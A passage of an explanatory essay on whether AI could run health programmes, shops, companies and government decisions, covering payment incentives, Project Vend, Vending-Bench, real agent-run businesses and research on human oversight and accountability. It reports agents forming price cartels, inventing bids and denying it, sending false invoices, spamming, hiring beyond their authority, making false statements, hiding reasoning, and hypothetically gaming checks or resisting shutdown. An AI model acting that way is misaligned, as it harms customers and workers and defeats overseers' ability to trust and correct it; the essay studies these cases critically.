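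EFF's lawsuit is about access to documents, and winning it would not end WISeR. CMS runs the programme under a 2010 law that lets it test new ways of paying for care, and plans to continue it until the end of 2031. CMS was still handing over more records when EFF published the ones it had.

### Software, pay or paperwork?

The delays look mostly administrative, and machine learning didn't cause the problems in Ohio and Washington. CMS launched the programme six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. In Washington, Virtix let only the employee who had submitted a request see its progress, so a request could stall when that person was on holiday.

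Another problem is that CMS pays the companies a share of the spending their denials prevent, though nothing for denials reversed on appeal. CMS also scores them on speed and accuracy, but EFF found that a low score cuts their pay by only 5% to 10%.

Suppose a company earns $200 for each denial and correctly denies 1,000 requests, earning $200,000. If it also wrongly denies 200 more and loses 10% of its pay for poor quality, it earns $216,000 if no appeals succeed. It still earns more than $200,000 if appeals reverse up to 88 of the 200. Its profit therefore depends on how many sick people give up on getting their denials reversed. A company could respond by setting its software to recommend more denials, but one that used only human reviewers would have the same incentive.

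This is another specification failure, like the hospital software's use of cost to measure illness. Money Medicare didn't spend is a proxy for waste avoided, but refusing a useful injection saves as much as refusing a useless one. In Utah the incentive is to approve, since Doctronic charges for renewals, and Oskowitz has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more of them. Neither payment depends on whether the patient is better off.

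Nobody outside the programme can say how often the AI itself is wrong. EFF asked for any tests of its accuracy and bias, and says important questions about the systems remain unanswered. To measure how often the AI errs, CMS could have independent doctors review a random sample of approved and denied requests without telling them the decision or the AI's recommendation. If the AI's recommendations were sound but the final denials weren't, the fault would lie with the companies' staff or their incentives.

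Across the three jobs, the evidence of benefit is strongest where the task is narrow and somebody checks what happens to patients. Reading mammograms meets both conditions, because a missed cancer is usually discovered later, whatever the software predicted. Renewing prescriptions is nearly as narrow, and Utah could check outcomes by comparing hospital admissions among Doctronic's patients with those among similar people who renew through a doctor. WISeR is furthest from meeting the two conditions. CMS can count the savings immediately, but it would have to follow the patients who went without treatment to find out whether the denials were right.

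## Could they manage companies?

Companies offer a quicker test than health care. A shop's owner can usually see within weeks whether it is making money, whereas Utah may need years to learn what happened to its patients. The aim also looks simple, since a company can measure its profit more easily than a court can measure justice. If a small shop fails, its owners lose some money and its customers go elsewhere. Several AI companies have therefore had agents run shops, some simulated and some real.

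### A fridge in San Francisco

In early 2025, the AI developer Anthropic let a version of its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesaler.

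Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. When one pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense because nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

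The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it said it would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. It then sent Anthropic's security staff many emails, and returned to normal after its notes recorded an imaginary meeting in which security had explained everything as an April Fool's joke. A shop can survive two days of this, but Anthropic could not work out what had triggered the episode or how it ended, so an owner would have no way to predict the next one.

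### A manager for the manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) update reports that Claudius's weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by December. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had shops in New York and London as well. It could see what it had paid for each item, track its customers, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. A person still had to approve its purchases.

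One of the most useful changes was a simple requirement that Claudius check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. This made its prices higher and its estimates more realistic, and Anthropic said it had rediscovered that bureaucracy matters.

Giving Claudius a boss helped much less. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic points out that both ran on the same model and so shared many weaknesses. The same problem would arise in a ministry that used one copy of a model to supervise another.

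Customers also kept finding new weaknesses. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. When told about shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, an employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had been elected chief executive.

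Anthropic then invited reporters at the Wall Street Journal to try. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the newsroom's agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The newspaper said reporters used forged board documents to strip the AI chief executive of its powers.

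Unlike most shoppers, these customers were trying to break the system. But a government agency that pays out money attracts people who try just as hard and have more to gain. Anthropic suspects that many of the failures came from training the models to be helpful, which makes an agent pleasant to work with but bad at protecting somebody else's money.

### A year in a simulator

Project Vend ran once in each place, so luck may have affected the results. A simulation allows a fairer comparison between models. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Some misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, then fell into loops and rarely recovered. These failures didn't cluster around the point when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory would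 probably not have prevented them.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. It gives each model $500 and a simulated year, with suppliers who overcharge, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored $8,018. That is fast progress, but Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. If that is right, the best model makes about a quarter of what a skilled person could. No group of people appears to have tested the estimate by playing the full year.

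Some models earned their money dishonestly. In a competitive version of the test, where several agents run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel, according to Futurism, and sent rivals to expensive suppliers, which it later denied doing. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refund requests. The models were told that they would be "judged solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year". Nobody in the simulation can sue or call a regulator, and angry customers cannot reduce the balance after the last day. A business that cheats its customers may therefore perform better in the simulator than it would in reality.

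It isn't clear that honesty has to cost money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But in the competitive version of Vending-Bench, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and quoted real prices to suppliers, and still beat Opus 4.7, which paid no refunds and invented quotes. Even GPT-5.5 joined price cartels, which are illegal in most countries.

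The simulator also differs from a real shop in what can happen. Its designers decided how sales respond to price, season and weather, and how suppliers cheat. In the real shop, a customer brought up onion futures without any designer having planned it.

### Shops with a lease

Andon Labs then signed a three-year lease on real premises in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna a company credit card and a budget of less than $100,000 to create a shop. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a boutique selling games, tote bags and books, where Luna chooses the products and prices. According to SFist (2026), Luna got the shop ready in time but failed to schedule any staff for opening day. The founders had said they didn't expect to make much money.

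Fortune (2026) reports that the agent running an Andon café advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. People still do the physical work, and Andon Labs has built in protections for them, which they probably need. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna, an AI manager, made false statements about its shop, monitored employees and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan by mistake. Software wrote that summary, so its details are less certain than the others here.

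The Stockholm café's agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) relays that the baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". These mistakes cost little, and the staff caught them because they could see the kitchen, which Mona couldn't. A ministry's software would have a similar limitation if it knew a family only from a form.

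Profits have been scarce. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. Two later experiments used much stronger models and removed most of the human help.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The researchers cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a web forum and spammed them. Another agent set itself to wait for over 40 hours in a row. Few people could build a business in three days with $300 either, but most wouldn't respond by sending strangers false invoices.

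*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Andon Labs set clearer limits. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
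| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did little business. It spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers after reading the delivery rule too literally. All three agents lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them, and the ranking is weak evidence of which would make the best manager. Fable sold permit reports to builders and programmes for funerals, but only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly covering its spending of about $1,710.

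The reported losses leave out the cost of running the models. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, that cost was about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent on everything else. However, 77 hours is a very short time for a new business, and most human founders also lose money at first.

### Playing chief executive

A chief executive makes fewer and larger decisions than a shopkeeper. In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at Cambridge described in *Harvard Business Review* a game in which 344 people, including students and bank executives, ran a simulated car maker. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the best of them on most measures, including market share and profit, but the game's board dismissed it sooner. The model had tuned the company closely to the conditions it knew and coped badly with sudden shocks, such as a pandemic-like collapse in demand. The best students had kept more room to change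 course.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may handle shocks better. The competitive vending test is more recent and measures strategy, since the agents have to respond to rivals who are also planning, but it only covers running vending machines. In both games, the designers chose which shocks would occur. An investor would want to know how a model copes with shocks nobody has thought of, and would need a record from real companies to find out.

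### How much of the work do agents lead?

AI developers have probably handed more work to AI than other companies have. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the level may be too high, but the rise may well be real because using the same method for six months should still show a trend. The figure measures who does the work, not who decides what the company should do.

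Agents have done much worse in independent tests of whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings. The best agent produced work a client would accept for 2.5% of them. That result predates every model released in 2026, so it is useful as a baseline but doesn't show what agents can do now.

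The two percentages also measure different things. Much AI research consists of code that software can check, whereas a client has to look at a drawing to notice a missing door. A company can also choose which work to give its agents, and will naturally pick tasks they do well.

### Directors that aren't people

Some companies have gone further, at least in their announcements. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named Tang Yu, a "virtual humanoid robot", as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, while people continued to run the parent company. NetDragon described Tang Yu's job as speeding up workflows, supplying data for decisions and assessing risks. NetDragon's shares did better than the Hong Kong market over the following months, but it is impossible to tell from one company's share price what Tang Yu contributed.

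In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds Kazakhstan's stakes in its railways, oil and uranium, announced that an AI system called SKAI would join its board as a voting member. A single vote can change a decision only if the other directors are split, and without published minutes outsiders can't tell how SKAI voted or whether anyone followed it.

Company law mostly bars such directors. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be human. Britain allows a company to be a director of another company but requires at least one human director, and software is neither a human nor a company. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies also reserves board seats for individuals, but a special law covers the fund, so the legal force of SKAI's vote is unclear. A board can still follow a machine's advice every time, as long as its human members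 remain answerable for the result.

### Customers can leave

Even if agents learn to run companies better than people, the skill would carry over to government only in part, because companies have protections against bad management that states lack. A customer who dislikes Luna's candles can go to another shop, but someone whose benefits stop can't apply to a rival ministry, and moving to another country is a drastic step. Companies also fail all the time, which is how an economy gets rid of many bad managers. If 100 shops try 100 different agents and 90 go bankrupt, the town still has ten good shops, whereas a country that tries one agent as its government has no others already running if that agent fails.

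Even in business, this protection depends on the shops being different. If all 100 agents ran on the same model, they might all misjudge the same supplier in the same week, or settle on the same high price without communicating.

Profit is also a much narrower aim than the public good. A bus company can raise its profit by dropping the route to a village where few people travel, which isn't a mistake if the aim is profit. A government has to consider how the villagers will get to hospital. It can't improve its results by dropping expensive citizens, as a company can with expensive customers.

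It is acceptable for a company to pursue profit partly because other people limit how it may do so. Laws against cartels, false invoices and starvation wages apply whether or not the manager agrees with them, and several of these agents broke such rules or nearly did. A government writes those laws, so an agent that replaced it would set the limits on its own conduct.

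## Does a person in charge catch the machine's mistakes?

Governments and companies usually answer worries about machine error by promising that a person will make the final decision. This is called human oversight, and it gives someone the duty and power to check, change or stop a system's decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for it. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials are free to disagree with the software. Only seven require the person's role to be "meaningful", and none defines the word precisely.

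Green concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight that policies on government algorithms expect of them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is also easy to get around, because an agency can have an employee approve each decision without reviewing it.

### What a reviewer needs

One woman's benefits stopped because her employer had misspelt her name. A reviewer who sees only her file and a fraud warning can't discover the mistake. He needs information the software didn't have, which he could get by phoning the employer. Petrov had such information in 1983, because radar had not confirmed the missiles. The doctors who reviewed Utah's prescription renewals often lacked it, because they worked from what the AI had gathered.

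The reviewer also needs time to make the call, enough experience to suspect a misspelling, and the authority to restart the payment himself. Disagreeing with the software must not put him at a disadvantage. If he has to write a page of reasons to overrule it but can agree with one click, or if his manager ranks staff by the number of cases they close, he will probably agree too often.

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Software that was nearly always right would need few changes, so the low rate doesn't prove the clerks were careless. But they were reportedly short of time and afraid of trouble with their supervisors, so the rate isn't good evidence that the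 software was accurate either.

### How many reviewers?

Suppose a welfare ministry's system makes 100,000 decisions every weekday, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each. The reviews take about 8,300 hours a day, which requires 1,042 reviewers if each reads files for eight hours without a break. If they read for six hours a day and work 220 of the year's 260 weekdays, the ministry needs about 1,640.

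A reviewer can read a short file in five minutes but can't get a payslip from an employer in that time. If a proper check took an hour, the ministry would need at least 12,500 reviewers, and using the machine would have little advantage over having them decide the claims themselves. It costs less to keep requiring a reviewer's signature but allow less time for each check.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

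In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months in 2022, its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours instead of about 100.

PxDx is rule-based. Cigna lists the diagnoses that justify each test or treatment, and the software picks out claims that don't match the list. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a patient who is also a doctor, although the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency.

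Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna says the system speeds up payment for routine tests and doesn't deny anyone care because it runs after the treatment. The company later argued in court that the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

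The speed doesn't show that the denials were wrong, since many of the claims may have fallen outside Cigna's rules. But nobody can notice an exception in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures can't have made the decisions more accurate. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit against Cigna to continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge rejected Cigna's reading of its own health plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He did not rule on whether the accusations are true. *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a filing by both sides, shows that they were still questioning witnesses in August 2026 and that the trial was scheduled for 30 November 2027.

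### Too much trust, or too little

Giving reviewers more time would not solve everything, because they may also trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. These results are compatible with the Swedish screening trial, in which AI helped radiologists find more cancers, because software that is usually right can improve the overall result even if people accept most of its mistakes.

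Rare errors are also easy to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images similar to airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer of a very accurate system has the same problem, because almost every file she opens has no errors.

However, people don't always defer to machines. Green cites evidence that London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. But Green also cites evidence that US judges regularly overrule software when it recommends releasing a defendant. Part of the difference may be that judges are more likely to be blamed for a wrong release than for a wrong detention.

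Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew, using a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more often than a human expert's. But in the second experiment, with 904 people, they were more likely to follow a negative prediction, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Reviewers like these would leave more of the machine's mistakes uncorrected for some groups than for others.

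The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this selective pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the pattern may also be less reliable than the second experiment suggested.

The best evidence that staff can catch errors in real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores calls to a child protection hotline by risk. For a time, a fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling the software could require a supervisor's approval. Staff also had information from the call and the family's records. The paper also reviews earlier research, which suggests that complex tasks and time pressure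 can make people rely too much on software, while having to answer for a decision reduces that reliance.

### Who is better alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, a machine alone and both together. On average, people with a machine did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (*g* = 0.64), so the average person with help did better than roughly 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (*g* = −0.23).

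When people working alone did better than the machine, the two together did better than either (*g* = 0.46). When the machine did better alone, adding people made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the machine was also right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the machine.

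Simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Suppose reviewers catch half of a system's errors but also wrongly overturn 3% of its correct decisions. The table shows the results for 100,000 decisions.

| | System wrong 4% of the time | System wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Errors the reviewers fix | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Correct decisions they overturn | 2,880 | 2,100 |
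| Errors after review | 4,880 | 17,100 |

The same reviewers greatly improve the bad system and make the good one worse. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch and *w* is the share of correct decisions they overturn. For the system that is wrong 4% of the time, *c* has to be more than 24 times *w*. So reviewers have to become more careful about overruling a system as it improves, just when its remaining errors are hardest to find.

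This doesn't prove that good systems should run without people. The count treats all errors as equal, but preventing one wrongful eviction may be worth wrongly delaying several payments. Vaccaro and colleagues also measured average performance in experiments, and a single disastrous decision has little effect on an average.

The effect of combining people and machines also depended on the task. It led to losses when people chose among set options (*g* = −0.27), but to an apparent gain when they created things such as text or images (*g* = 0.19, which could be due to chance). Most of the government decisions in dispute are choices among set options, such as whether to pay, refuse or investigate.

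### Experiments with language models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but newer ones have given similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

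AI agents did the searching and reading for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the details may be wrong. The 2024 analysis found no clear difference between AI that explained its answers and AI that didn't, while the newer one found that people gained more from AI that did. Neither result shows what effect the explanations themselves had, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

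In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects people from a language model's mistakes. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on using AI critically, six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the advice unchanged, and their diagnostic accuracy averaged 85%. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases, and accuracy averaged 73%. The trial shows that trained doctors didn't catch all the errors, but because no group worked without AI, it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

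### Losing the skill

A reviewer who stops doing a job may gradually lose the ability to check it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after.

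The drop is worrying, but the study didn't randomly assign the use of AI, so something else may have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths with or without AI. The patients may also have differed, especially if doctors chose which ones to examine with AI.

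A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
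| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors ended up about where they had started, so they had neither lost skill nor learned from the AI. The trial is longer than the Polish study, but it has few doctors, one of whom did only 14 colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a small gain. The two studies also used different measures, so it is still unclear whether AI erodes this skill.

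### Better ways to use people

Green would make agencies show that human oversight works before they rely on it. They could test it with a method from airport security, where software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener reports them. A ministry could put files with known errors into its reviewers' queues and measure what share they catch. This would also give the reviewers a reason to stay alert.

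An agency can also have reviewers make their own decision before they see the machine's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. They followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice simply came with an explanation, but they still followed some of it, and they liked these designs least.

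Having people judge a case before they see the machine's answer may not help when the machine is more accurate than they are. In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases, some with the help of a language model. Accuracy was 75% with conventional resources, 82% when clinicians gave their opinion before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The gap between the last two is small and may be due to chance. Judging first also takes a person as long as deciding the case without the machine, so the ministry couldn't do it for 100,000 decisions a day.

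A system can abstain on hard cases and pass them to people without a recommendation. In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues trained software to decide when to rely on an AI's reading of a mammogram and when to defer to radiologists. On past UK data, it cut false positives by 25% compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers. This was a simulation, and abstention doesn't help when a system gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

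Random audits can find mistakes even where the system reports high confidence, because auditors don't use its confidence to choose cases. If the ministry drew 300 decisions a day and spent an hour on each, it would need about 38 auditors instead of more than 1,000 reviewers. With an error rate of 4%, they would find about 240 errors in a month of 20 working days. A sample that size would give the error rate to within about half a percentage point, and might reveal that many of the errors involved the same occupation. US states already investigate random samples of unemployment claims, including denied ones, so such audits are practical. They check the system but don't help a person whose case isn't drawn.

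A person harmed by a mistaken decision needs a way to appeal, preferably to someone who decides the case afresh. Van Terheyden, a patient insured by Cigna, lost his first appeal over a blood test when another Cigna doctor reviewed it. He won seven months after the test, when an outside doctor reviewed his medical record. According to the health research organisation KFF, private Medicare plans fully or partly reversed about 82% of the denials of advance approval that patients appealed in 2023. But patients appealed fewer than 12% of the denials, and those with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the other denials may not have been wrong as often.

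Cigna expected even fewer appeals, estimating that 5% of people would contest a PxDx denial. At that rate, people would appeal about 15,000 of 300,000 denials. A company that counted the other 285,000 as correct would greatly overestimate its system's accuracy, so it should also randomly audit denials that nobody appealed.

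## Who answers for a wrong decision, and what gives a machine the right to decide?

Audits and appeals can reveal a wrong decision, but somebody then has to answer for it. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, correct it if it was wrong, and bear the consequences. A machine can help explain and correct a decision, but it can't bear consequences as a person does.

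A language model can write a convincing explanation of any decision, but the explanation may leave out what influenced the decision. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by putting hints about the answer in exam questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models may do better. Officials also give reasons that aren't their real ones, but a court can question them under oath and read their emails.

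Software can reverse a payment in seconds if it has permission, but correcting a mistake usually requires someone outside the system who can find the missing fact and overrule the system's decision.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) explains why consequences affect a machine differently. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could hide the problem by loosening the accuracy settings so that the run finishes. A scientist who knowingly did this would risk her career, and she would know that beforehand. The agent has no career to lose, although engineers can retrain it or switch it off.

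Someone whose benefits depend on an agent may not care whether it behaves well out of fear or because of its training. If good training prevents more mistakes than the threat of dismissal does, she is better off with the machine. But the machine can't compensate her for its mistakes, so people must. Developers might one day build systems that care about their own future, but DeBardeleben warns that such a system might hide its defects or resist being shut down.

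### The responsibility gap

If a candle sets fire to a house, people blame whoever lit it if it burned normally, and the manufacturer if it exploded. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that both judgements depend on control, and that nobody has that control over machines that learn. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

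He also points out that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. A system that keeps learning this way while in use therefore can't govern without error. Most government systems stop learning before an agency starts using them, so developers can test the exact version that will make the decisions. That gives them more control than Matthias's lift company had, although tests don't find every mistake.

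Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning. This weakens his argument considerably, because people can foresee that a system will fail without foreseeing how. An agency that knows its system's error rate has foreseen the errors, even if it can't name any of the victims.

Blame is also only part of what can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four:

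- Culpability: nobody deserves blame for a harm, because nobody could predict or prevent it.
- Moral accountability: people can't explain their own actions to each other, like a doctor who can't tell a patient why the software diagnosed cancer.
- Public accountability: citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency, perhaps because a private contractor made the important choices and keeps them secret.
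- Active responsibility: the people who build or use a system don't see it as their job to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to do so.

The division is useful because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A victim can be compensated without learning why the decision was made, or receive a clear explanation that doesn't establish who should pay. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also note that these gaps can arise without machine learning. Large bureaucracies have long spread decisions over so many people that no one was clearly to blame, and Robodebt's software didn't learn from data.

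Some philosophers think the gap in culpability is acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse when nobody is to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. Engineers do have much clearer standards for bridges than for benefits software, but regulators could reduce this problem by writing standards.

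### Who gets the blame in practice

People often find somebody to blame even when responsibility is unclear. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. Elish compares the operator, who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by taking the force of a crash.

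Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of the cooling water, and the one they relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a pipe and kept the reactor running.

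Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat, but she had no part in designing the car.

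These are case studies of famous accidents, so they don't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. In the Robodebt case, though, senior officials took some of the blame. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. But it could penalise only those who still worked for the government.

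### The gap as a choice

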